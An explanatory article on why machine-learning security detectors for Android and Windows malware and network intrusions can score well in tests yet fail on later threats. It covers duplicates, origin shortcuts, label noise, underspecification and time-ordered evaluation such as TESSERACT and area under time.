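# Hidden overfitting and underfitting in black-box security detectors when threats change

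## What are overfitting and underfitting in a security detector, and when are they hidden?

A security detector is a program that separates attacks from ordinary activity. Antivirus software uses detectors to find malware (malicious programs), network monitors use them to find intrusions, and chatbot operators use them to catch prompts written to misuse the system. Many detectors are now classifiers built by machine learning. An algorithm takes a large set of examples labelled "attack" or "harmless" and adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match the labels. The function is useful only if it also classifies new, unlabelled inputs correctly.

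An overfitted detector has learned accidental features of its training examples, while an underfitted one has missed patterns that the examples contained. Ordinary testing exposes both faults as long as future inputs resemble the collected ones. Because threats change, a detector can have an excellent test score and still have either fault when it enters service.

### From a file to a verdict

One example is the malware detector that Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained for *EMBER2024*, a public collection of 3.2 million files. The files came from VirusTotal, a website that scans uploads with about 70 antivirus products. Software converts each file, without running it, into 2,568 numbers called features. These describe, for example, the file's size, how random its bytes look, what its header contains, how many certificates its digital signature holds and which of 76 text patterns occur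 in it.

The detector is a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Together, the trees give the file a score from 0 to 1. If the threshold is 0.80, the detector flags a file that scores 0.93 as malware and passes one that scores 0.79. The detector's operating point is the threshold in use, together with the error rates it produces.

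Joyce and colleagues labeled a file malicious when at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it, and harmless when none did on a repeat scan at least 30 days after the first upload. They discarded everything in between. A detector will probably look better on a collection without these disputed files than it would in use, where it would still encounter them. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) advise against removing uncertain cases from test data, because the remaining cases no longer represent the problem.

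### How to measure a detector

The detection rate (also called the true-positive rate or recall) is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The EMBER2024 detector caught 94.48% of the malware in its test when the threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of harmless files.

Precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, measures how far an analyst can trust an alarm, which neither rate does. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and detection rate R, or 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. Half of the files in the EMBER2024 test set are malware, a far larger share than most computers would receive. In the table below, the detector's two rates stay fixed and only the share of malware among 100,000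 files changes.

| Share of malware | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,240 of 50,000 | 500 | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 945 of 1,000 | 990 | 48.8% | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 94 of 100 | 999 | 8.6% | 0.16 |

AUC, a popular measure, would be identical in all three rows. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate, and it equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, whatever the threshold. Joyce and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9949 for their detector in one place and 0.9969 in another, both close to the maximum of 1. Arp and colleagues show how such a result can mislead, using artificial data with one attack per hundred harmless inputs. The curve looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many security tasks.

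### What the textbooks mean by overfitting

Figures like these mean little if they come from the examples used in training. In Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, one student prepares for an exam by memorising old papers and another by learning the patterns behind them. If the exam recycles old questions, the memoriser wins. Only fresh questions separate the two. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training as a held-out test set, and use the error on that set to estimate the error on all future inputs of the same sort. (Error here is simply the share of wrong verdicts.)

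When labelled data are scarce, developers can use cross-validation. They split the training data into, for example, ten parts, train ten times on nine of the parts, measure the error each time on the part left out, and average the results. They also need a separate validation set for choosing between versions of the detector. If they use the test set each time they choose, they can overfit to it as well, and they will have no unused data left to reveal the problem.

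Comparing a detector's training error with its held-out error shows whether it underfits or overfits. If both errors are high and close together, the detector underfits, perhaps because its function is too simple for the pattern. If the training error is much lower than the held-out error, the detector overfits. The difference between the two errors is called the generalisation gap.

Large neural networks can have no training error and still predict new data well, although textbooks long taught that such a model has almost certainly overfitted. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained ever larger models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The test error fell, rose to a peak at the size where the model could only just fit every example, and then fell again, below its earlier minimum. They named this curve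 double descent. Their explanation is that a model at the peak can fit every point only with an irregular function, whereas a much larger model can fit them all in many ways, and training tends to settle on a smooth one.

Researchers dispute how complete that explanation is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old theorems already cover it, because they bound the error on new data by the training error plus a term that grows with the compressed size of the model. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply to all accounts of this kind that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a complete theory of deep networks as still elusive. A perfect training score doesn't count for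 or against a detector, so testers must judge it on held-out data.

The theory also leaves open how a detector will perform when threats change, which is the question that matters most in security. The standard guarantees assume that training examples, test examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The textbook says we would be "dead in the water" without some assumption about how old and new data relate.

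### Three parts of the error in use

Once that assumption goes, a single generalisation gap is too coarse. The error of a detector in use is a sum of three parts:

error in use = training error + (test error − training error) + (error in use − test error)

Suppose a detector has an error of 1% in training, 2% on a held-out test set from the same collection, and 25% on later threats. Textbooks measure overfitting by the gap between training and test error. That gap is only 1 point here, so by that standard the detector shows little overfitting, even though its error rises by 23 points between the test set and later threats.

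Ng's (2022) handbook for engineers, *Machine Learning Yearning*, uses the same split and calls the parts bias, variance and data mismatch. In one example, a cat recogniser has 1% error on its training data, 1.5% on unseen pictures from the same sources and 10% on pictures from users' phones, which clearly indicates mismatch. The faults can also occur together. Errors of 10%, 11% and 20% on the same three sets would suggest that the recogniser has learned its training data poorly and also suffers from mismatch.

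This calculation requires both held-out data from the same collection as the training data and data from the later setting, and many evaluations don't have both. Without the held-out data, the developers of the imaginary detector would see 1% error in training and 25% on later threats, conclude that it had memorised its examples, and try the usual remedies, such as a simpler model. Those remedies would address at most 1 of the 24 percentage points between the two error rates. EMBER2024 has a version of this problem. Its training files come from 52 weeks and its test files from the following 12 weeks, which is a more realistic test than a random split, but the score combines both gaps.

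Each gap is also an estimate, with its own sources of error. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-classification benchmarks, copying the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Chance could not explain the drops, since a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point either way. (A 1-point gap between training and test accuracy may therefore be noise when the test set is small.) Recht and colleagues concluded that slight differences between the old and new images caused most of the drop. Years of tuning against the old test sets seemed a less likely cause, because the newest and most heavily tuned models should then have lost the most accuracy, and they lost the least.

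Those classifiers were not under attack, and the researchers were trying to keep the data the same, but security detectors have neither advantage. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) studies detectors that judge a program by what it does when it runs. It reports performance of over 90% with earlier test methods, which ran programs in a sandbox (an isolated test machine), but about 20% to 50% on real users' computers, depending on the set-up.

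### Hidden overfitting

A detector has hidden overfitting when it relies on patterns that hold throughout the collected data, including the test portion, but not in use. Arp and colleagues give the example of a network detector whose training attacks came mostly from one region of the network. The detector may learn to flag that region's address range. This also works on the test attacks, since they came from the same region, so the gap between training and test performance stays small. The problem appears only in the last term of the sum, when attacks come from elsewhere.

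Hidden overfitting may not explain all of the imaginary detector's 23-point gap. Some later attacks may have nothing in common with the old data, in which case no detector trained on those data could have caught them. Hidden overfitting is one of several possible explanations, and establishing it takes evidence beyond the size of the gap.

### Hidden underfitting

A good average score can also hide underfitting, where the detector has not learned some kinds of attack or some kinds of harmless input. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 attacks, of which 950 belong to common kinds and 50 to rare ones. If the detector catches 99% of the common attacks and 10% of the rare ones, its overall detection rate is still about 94.6%. Textbook underfitting produces a high training error, but when underfitting is hidden, the training error can be low too, because the rare kinds count for as little in the training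 average as in the test average.

The fault becomes serious when the mix of attacks changes. If the rare kinds grow to half of all attacks, the same detector catches 54.5% of them all, although it has become no worse at detecting any single kind. On a chart of monthly scores, this drop would be hard to distinguish from hidden overfitting.

Real collections are lopsided enough to make the example realistic. Malware analysts sort attacks into families, which are groups that share code, origin or method. In EMBER2024, 12 families account for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. Those small families contain at most 15,620 of the 1,616,000 malicious files, so a detector could miss all of them and its detection rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

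The average may also leave out some kinds of attack. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had flagged at first, keeping them out of both the training and test sets. When they ran the detector on these files together with the harmless test files, AUC fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542, which means a random harmless file outscored a random malicious one about 4.6% of the time instead of 0.3%, roughly fifteen times as often. They put more weight on the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which dropped from 0.9971 to 0.5722. Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of malware, which made up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of this one. As the table above showed, precision falls with the share of malware even if the detector works just as well. The same caution applies to their trial with 75 families absent from the training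 data, where this measure was 0.8992 and malware made up less than 1% of the files.

"Hidden overfitting" and "hidden underfitting" are descriptive labels that rarely appear in the research literature. Researchers mostly write about shortcut learning (a detector relies on a feature that separates the classes for reasons unrelated to the attack), underspecification (many different detectors pass the same test but behave differently in use), dataset bias and drift. Those terms refer to causes or conditions, while the two labels used here refer to faults that an evaluator can't see in the usual score.

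### Two kinds of black box

Both faults are harder to find when people cannot read a detector's reasons, which is often the case. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are proprietary. Pedreschi (2018) makes the same distinction between incomprehensible and secret models in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*.

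The EMBER2024 detector is a black box only because it is complex. Anyone can download it and its training features, but its 500 trees have up to 64 end points each, or as many as 32,000 in total, which is too many for anyone to understand by reading them. A commercial antivirus product is a black box to its customers because its workings are secret. A customer submits a file and gets back a verdict, perhaps with the name of a malware family.

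An investigator with the open detector can retrain it on other data, break down its training error by family, or remove a suspicious feature and see how the score changes. With the secret one, she can only choose inputs and record the outputs. Arp and colleagues observe that security researchers typically apply machine learning as a black box, and that false associations in the data often go unidentified as a result.

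### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between a detector's training data and the inputs that reach it later. If x is an input's features and y is its label, the probability of a given pair, p(x, y), factors as either p(x) · p(y|x) or p(y) · p(x|y). Each standard kind of shift corresponds to a change in one of these factors.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between input and label stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older volunteers were hard to find, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have distinguished the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Real patients would have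 looked quite different from that sample.

Label shift is a change in p(y), here the share of attacks, while attacks and harmless inputs each look the same as before. In the precision table above, label shift is the only change, so the detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same while precision falls sharply as attacks become rarer.

In concept shift, the relation p(y|x) itself changes. This can happen with malware even though a file that steals passwords does not become harmless, because the detector classifies files by their features, and malicious and harmless files can share the same features. Suppose nearly all programs compressed with a certain tool are malicious this year, and next year a large software company adopts the tool. Most files with those feature values would then be harmless.

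Security papers do not distinguish these three kinds of shift consistently. Strictly, concept drift is concept shift that happens over time. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, note that the field commonly uses the term for all three kinds because their effects are hard to separate in a finite sample. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) applies it to any change over time in the statistical properties of the data. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) instead reserves "covariate shift" for malware from different sources and uses "temporal shift" for malware that changes over time.

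*Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) excludes shifts in the inputs on the ground that they do not affect performance. That would be true of a detector that had learned the correct relation between inputs and labels for all inputs, including those unlike its training data, but few detectors have. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can mislabel cartoons of them, even though the correct labels are the same.

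Alam and colleagues tried to measure covariate shift and concept shift separately in two collections of Android apps, Drebin and APIGraph. Both estimates grew over the first year after training. But the estimate of concept shift is indirect. It compares a trained network's internal representations from month to month, and these could change because the inputs changed, even if what counts as malware stayed the same.

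## Why can a detector that has learned the wrong thing still pass its test?

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling the examples they have collected and setting some aside. The test set therefore resembles the training set and shares its faults, which is why the network detector that had learned an address range could still pass.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Malware authors release the same program many times with small changes, and collectors pick up the same file from several places. When copies end up in both the training and test data, a detector can pass the test by recognising programs it has already seen. This is a form of leakage, which means that training used information that would not be available when the detector is deployed.

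Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, measured the effect on Android malware. One of their two collections uses the features of Drebin, a 2014 detector that reads an app's requested permissions, network addresses and similar properties. They counted two apps as duplicates when all their features were identical, since a detector can't tell such apps apart. About half of the training data were duplicates. Removing repeats and copies of earlier apps left only 6.3% of the malware from July 2020, the first test month.

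They trained six types of detector on apps from January 2019 to June 2020 and tested them on the next 18 months, with and without duplicates. One was a neural network trained by contrastive learning, which pulls apps of the same class together and pushes the classes apart. Its F1 fell from 74.7% with duplicates to 57.4% without them. The F1 of XGBoost, a set of decision trees like the EMBER2024 detector, fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%. Anyone choosing by the original scores would have picked the neural network, which was 11 points ahead of XGBoost with the duplicates but 2 points behind without them.

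The score without duplicates is more informative about new threats, because a lookup table could catch apps whose features exactly match known malware, without any machine learning. Duplicates also circulate in real life, so including them is reasonable if the goal is to estimate the share of incoming files that a detector will catch, and if duplicates are as common in use as in the collection.

Leakage is harder to rule out for large language models because their makers often don't disclose the training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) simulated leakage by adding test examples to the training data of a small model that they trained to find security flaws in code. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

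They then looked for real leakage in seven existing language models. They gave each model the first halves of 100 functions from a public test collection and of 100 notes by developers on code changes, and asked it to complete them. No model reproduced any of them. This result does not rule out leakage, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, but it is a reason not to assume leakage whenever test data are public.

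### Origin as a shortcut

A detector can also pass by recognising where an example came from. Arp and colleagues found this problem in AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus products come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores origin will therefore tend to collect harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese stores.

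To measure the consequences, they trained the Drebin detector on 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones, and varied the sources:

| Source of harmless apps | Source of malware | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Anzhi and AppChina (Chinese stores) | 0.970 |
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.886 |
| Anzhi | Anzhi | 0.838 |
| AppChina | AppChina | 0.807 |

When the malware came from Google Play instead of the Chinese stores, the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

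The detector had partly learned to tell app stores apart. Arp and colleagues inspected it and found that the address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards a "harmless" verdict. Malware on Google Play might also be harder to catch, since it has already slipped past Google's checks. But that is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because malware from the Chinese stores was not easy to catch when the harmless apps came from the same store (last two rows of the table).

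### Labels from other detectors

Malware collections commonly take their labels from antivirus products, as EMBER2024 does. Suppose those products recognise 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and the other 100 are labelled harmless. A new detector that imitates the products perfectly will have a measured detection rate of 100%, although it misses one malicious file in ten. A better detector that caught all 1,000 would score worse, because the extra 100 would count as false alarms.

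Some label errors are easy to repair. Arp and colleagues randomly flipped 9.7% of the labels in a training set, and a published cleaning method found 84% of the flipped labels while wrongly flagging only 0.2% of the correct ones. But random errors are probably the easy case. Antivirus products are likely to miss the same new or unusual files, and a learning algorithm can learn errors that follow a pattern.

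Researchers now also use language models to label examples. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found that 15 had, or probably had, at least partly failed to check these labels properly.

### Tuning on the test data

A test score is also too high if the developers used the test set to make choices. For example, suppose 20 versions of a detector each catch 90% of attacks in the long run. On a test with 1,000 attacks, each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard errors too high, so developers who choose it would report nearly 92%. In practice the versions make many of the same mistakes, which makes the overestimate smaller.

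This effect is small compared with that of duplicates or mixed origins. Recht and colleagues similarly found that years of tuning against the same image tests explained little of the later drop in accuracy. The danger is greater when choosing the threshold. A threshold that flags exactly 1% of the harmless test inputs may flag several times that share on another network, where ordinary traffic looks different.

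Test data can also influence a detector before training begins. Arp and colleagues call this data snooping and list several forms. For example, researchers may select features using the whole dataset, or calculate how rare each word is across the training and test texts together. They may also mix old and new samples, so that the detector trains on threats newer than some of those it is tested on. A time-ordered test prevents this last form.

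### Weak baselines

The faults described so far make a test too easy. Running a simple method, known as a baseline, on the same data would often reveal this, because the baseline would also score well.

Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of several neural networks, calculates 115 features for every network packet. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that uses only the number of packets in a ten-second window. The rule flags a window if its count is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third quartile of the counts in clean traffic. They tested both methods on an infection by Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%.

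The rule succeeded on this recording because packet counts changed sharply when the attack began, and all harmless activity seemed to stop at the same moment. A real attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic. The result shows that this test could not justify Kitsune's complexity. Arp and colleagues stress that it does not show that the rule would work in practice, or that Kitsune could not catch other attacks.

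They found a similar problem in VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in program code. Certain buffer sizes (amounts of reserved memory) occurred almost only in safe code. Of 116 buffers of size 32, for example, 115 were in safe snippets. A simple linear classifier that counted short sequences of symbols caught 96.3% of the flawed snippets, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same false-positive rate. The network was probably not using the order of the code at all, although that kind of network was chosen because it can.

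A baseline also has to be well tuned. Alam and colleagues gave every type of detector the same number of tuning trials, and XGBoost did much better than in an earlier study on the same data, mainly because they tried up to 400 rounds of tree-building and the earlier study tried at most 100. When they retrained the detectors every month with 50 newly labelled apps, XGBoost reached an F1 of 82.2% on the Drebin data, compared with 73.5% for the best neural network.

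Differences in testing may explain why published rankings contradict one another. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes three careful comparisons of intrusion detectors. One ranks random forests (large groups of decision trees) first, another feed-forward neural networks, and the third recurrent neural networks. Le attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how the studies ran their evaluations, which can shift a score by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

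### How common are these faults?

Arp and colleagues audited 30 papers that the four leading security conferences had published over ten years. Two reviewers read each paper and looked for ten pitfalls:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers at least partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 90% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 17% to 50% |
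| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice | 73% |
| Spurious correlations | The detector relies on shortcuts | 17% to 50% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test data | 17% to 50% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Comparisons are missing or too weak | 17% to 50% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The scores do not suit the task | over 50% |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 17% to 50% |
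| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody considers the limits of a laboratory test | over 50% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the detector itself | over 50% |

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so the true figures may be higher. That is especially likely for shortcuts, because many papers did not try to explain their detector's decisions, so the reviewers could not tell what it relied on. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. On average, they agreed that their own work had 2.77 of the pitfalls.

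The audit counts faults but does not measure how much each one inflated a score. It also covers prominent papers that the reviewers selected rather than a random sample.

Evertz and colleagues repeated the exercise for 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that centered on language models, using a list of nine pitfalls adapted to such models. Every paper had at least one. Leakage was present or likely in 47 of them, but in 27 of those cases the reviewers inferred it from circumstances, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. The failed attempts to make models recite test data show that this inference can be wrong.

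### One test score, many different detectors

Faulty data push every detector trained on them towards the same mistake. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described another way for a bad model to pass. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score nearly the same on held-out data but behave differently on other data. Developers cannot tell these models apart by their test scores, so which one they get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines a neural network's starting values, among other things.

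Their simplest example is an epidemic. If each infected person passes on a disease at a rate of β per day for D days, early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. The early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.45 and D = 4. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, and more data from those weeks would not settle which is right. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 12% in the second.

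D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with real data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The models performed about equally well on British patients but varied far more on patients from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so the British test was almost useless for picking a model that would also work for the other patients.

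This helps developers tell the two problems apart. If the problem is a shortcut in the data, retraining with a new seed will usually produce the same fault, and every version's performance will drop by about the same amount on new data. If the problem is an underspecified procedure, the drop will differ between versions, and some versions may be fine. The two problems can also occur together.

A security detector's performance can vary a lot with the random seed. Alam and colleagues reran a published Android detector, a neural network that its developers retrain every month, with the original code, data and settings, changing only the seed. Over the test months, the best of five runs had an average F1 of 79.3% and the worst 68.7%. If a new method beats an old one by a few points in a single run, the seed alone could explain the difference.

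Duplicates can magnify this luck. In January 2021, 348 of the 385 malicious apps in the Drebin collection had identical features, so a network that misjudged that combination missed at least 90% of the malware. Five simple neural networks that differed only in their seeds had F1 scores of 94.0%, 93.7%, 24.8%, 24.6% and 21.4% that month. Removing the duplicates got rid of such extremes, but in four test months the scores still had a standard deviation of more than 5 points.

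These comparisons cover only the months after training. Underspecification also requires the networks to have scored nearly equally on held-out data from the training period. The results are therefore strong evidence that the seed affects performance on later data, but weaker evidence that an ordinary test would have failed to separate the good networks from the bad.

### What remains after the known corrections

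In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested whether a carefully cleaned collection would solve most of these problems in Android malware detection. They first reviewed 158 papers that proposed detectors, which typically report an F1 of around 95%. Only 60% of the papers included a comparison with an existing detector. Of the 25 detectors with public code that suited the study, 15 needed major repairs to run. Tegegn and Rubin chose six of the other ten, including Drebin.

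They then assembled 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023, half of them malicious, all from Google Play so that detectors could not infer the label from where an app came from. They kept one version of each app. Each malicious app had at least five antivirus detections in a recent scan, and each harmless app had none. They trained the detectors on two years of data and tested them on the next two, repeating this over ten overlapping four-year periods.

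The six detectors' average F1 ranged from 65.1% in the worst period to 93.5% in the best. The period mattered more than the choice of detector, and each detector beat the others on some measure in at least one period. The detectors also tended to fail on the same apps. In one difficult period, 72.9% of the apps that Drebin or a second detector misclassified were misclassified by both. Half the apps in these tests were malware. With a more realistic share of 10%, F1 was 19.7% lower on average.

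Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive detector that uses only the names of the packages into which programmers group their code and ignores what the app does. Its F1 averaged only about 5% below that of Drebin, the best detector overall, and in one period it beat all six detectors.

They conclude that detectors often succeed through correlations that have little to do with malicious behaviour. The naive detector shows that, even on a cleaned test, a detector that has learned names may score about as well as one that has learned about behaviour. It doesn't prove their conclusion on its own, since Drebin could reach a similar score by using permissions and other meaningful features.

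For comparison, a repeat of the experiment covered eight periods and used malware from another archive, VirusShare, and harmless apps from AndroZoo. In this data, the malicious apps were much smaller than the harmless ones, averaging 7.3 megabytes against 17.5. A detector using only file size reached an average precision (the area under the curve of precision against detection rate) of 72.3%, compared with 51.6% on the Google Play data, which is hardly better than guessing.

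The mixed sources also seemed to hide the detector's ageing. From the first test year to the second, the detection rate fell 12.9 points on the Google Play data but only 2.2 points with mixed sources. Tegegn and Rubin suspect that differences between the archives outweighed changes in malware. If so, a time-ordered test can miss a shortcut that stays the same from year to year.

### When is a correlation a valid signal?

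Arp and colleagues point out that such a correlation can be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another. In AndroZoo, apps from Chinese stores are more likely to be malware, so a company that screens apps from many stores could reasonably treat origin as evidence. Origin is useless to Google when it screens apps for its own store, because every app has the same origin.

One way to tell whether a detector has learned the wrong thing is to ask whether the correlation it relies on would still hold if the data source or the attacker changed. Relying on play.google.com fails when the source changes, as the drop in Drebin's detection rate showed. Relying on buffer sizes would probably fail too, since there is no reason a buffer of size 32 should be safe in other programs.

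Package names remained informative on Google Play apps from later years, but a malware author can rename the packages without changing anything the app does. By contrast, malware that makes money by sending text messages needs the ability to send them. Alam and colleagues found that this ability was among the features that mattered consistently to XGBoost over a year, although many harmless apps send messages as well.

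A correlation that an attacker could easily break may still be worth using for a while. Lists of known malicious addresses rely on such correlations, and their users expect to update them constantly. But these successes are not evidence that a detector will recognise new attacks. Arp and colleagues recommend that developers define a detector's objective in advance and then check whether the correlations it has learned fit that objective. Developers who define the objective after seeing the results can justify almost any feature that raised the score.

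## How much detection is lost on later threats?

A deployed detector mostly faces attacks newer than its training data. A random split does not reproduce this because it puts old and new examples in both the training and test sets. The detector can therefore learn from examples newer than those it is tested on.

Suppose a malware family appears in March and has ten versions by the end of the year. Developers then set aside a random tenth of the year's files for testing and train the detector on the rest. If the March version is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are all there too is about one in a billion, so the detector has almost certainly trained on some of the later versions. In real use, it would have had to detect the March version without training on any member of the family. Removing exact copies does not solve this problem, because the versions differ.

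### Three rules for a realistic test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how far such tests had inflated published results on Android malware. They proposed three rules:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the attacks and the harmless examples come from the same dates.
3. The share of attacks in the test data matches the share in real use.

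Earlier researchers had proposed the first rule. The second matters because researchers often collect malware and harmless apps separately. If all the malware is from 2013 and all the harmless apps are from 2016, a detector can separate them by looking for Android functions that did not exist in 2013. The third rule requires an estimate of how common malware is. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8% of apps, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%.

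The table shows the F1 of two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, tested on 129,728 apps from AndroZoo dated 2014 to 2016. MaMaDroid models which functions in an app call which others. Malware made up 10% of both the training and test data.

| Test arrangement | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
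| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules | 0.58 | 0.32 |

An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the whole loss on later threats. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99, using a random split and a collection that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware to 90% in training and testing, but still trained only on apps older than the test apps, Drebin had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96. A program that flagged every app would have scored 0.95 on that test, with a precision of 90% and a detection rate of 100%.

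Some of the drop in the table may come from a smaller and less varied training set rather than from time. With the random split, the detectors trained on 90% of the apps from all three years, but under the three rules they trained only on apps from 2014.

### Area under time

A time-ordered test produces one score for each month or year, which makes detectors hard to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore summarised the scores in a single number, the area under time (AUT):

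AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of (P(k+1) + P(k))/2

Here N is the number of test periods and P(k) is the detector's performance in period k, usually its F1 score. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. If a detector's monthly F1 scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, the pair averages are 0.85, 0.725 and 0.575, and the AUT is their mean, 2.15/3, or about 0.72.

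The AUT of 0.72 doesn't show that the detector's score has fallen to 0.50, which is the best guide to how it is doing now. AUT measures a detector's average level over the test, so the same four scores in reverse order would also give 0.72. One detector can therefore be improving while another with the same AUT gets worse.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, show that an average can hide large changes in performance over time. They trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it, without retraining, on apps from the next four years. Its F1 was 0.85 in ten-fold cross-validation, and its AUT over the 48 months was 0.50. By year, the AUT was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. Over three-month periods, it fell from 0.75 in the first to 0.14 in the last, but the decline was not steady, and the AUT was still 0.55 in the second-to-last period.

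The length of the test can also change which detector looks best. Over the first 24 months, DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, had an AUT of 0.64 against Drebin's 0.61. Pendlebury and colleagues had also found the neural network more durable over two years. Over all 48 months the advantage disappeared, and DeepDrebin had an AUT of 0.49 against Drebin's 0.50. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) also found no strong link between the type of algorithm and the loss over time. The study compared nine algorithms on two datasets but left their settings at the defaults, so a well-tuned algorithm might have lost noticeably less.

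The AUT also gives every month the same weight, however few apps it contains. *EXE-Bench* makes a related criticism of earlier work on Windows malware, where researchers had ignored the number of samples in each quarter. (*EXE-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests Windows detectors on files collected five years after their training data.)

### Most of the loss is missed malware

In Kan and colleagues' four-year test, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75, but its detection rate averaged only 0.39. Missed malware is easy to overlook because it triggers no alarm.

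A much longer test shows the same pattern. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because AndroZoo had no usable entries for that year. About 37% are malware, meaning that at least four antivirus products flagged them. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping back the last month of each year as an ordinary held-out test. These are the results for LightGBM, a set of decision trees:

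| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three detectors, including a neural network, lost about as much. The first row uses apps from the same two years as the training data, so this comparison is cleaner than the one that uses cross-validation over a whole collection.

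The averages hide large differences between years. The 2016–2017 average has a standard deviation of 28 points. If repeated runs gave similar results, F1 must have been near 87% in 2016 and 32% in 2017. Haque and colleagues do describe a sharp drop between those years, followed by a partial recovery in 2019–2022 and another drop from 2023 to 2024.

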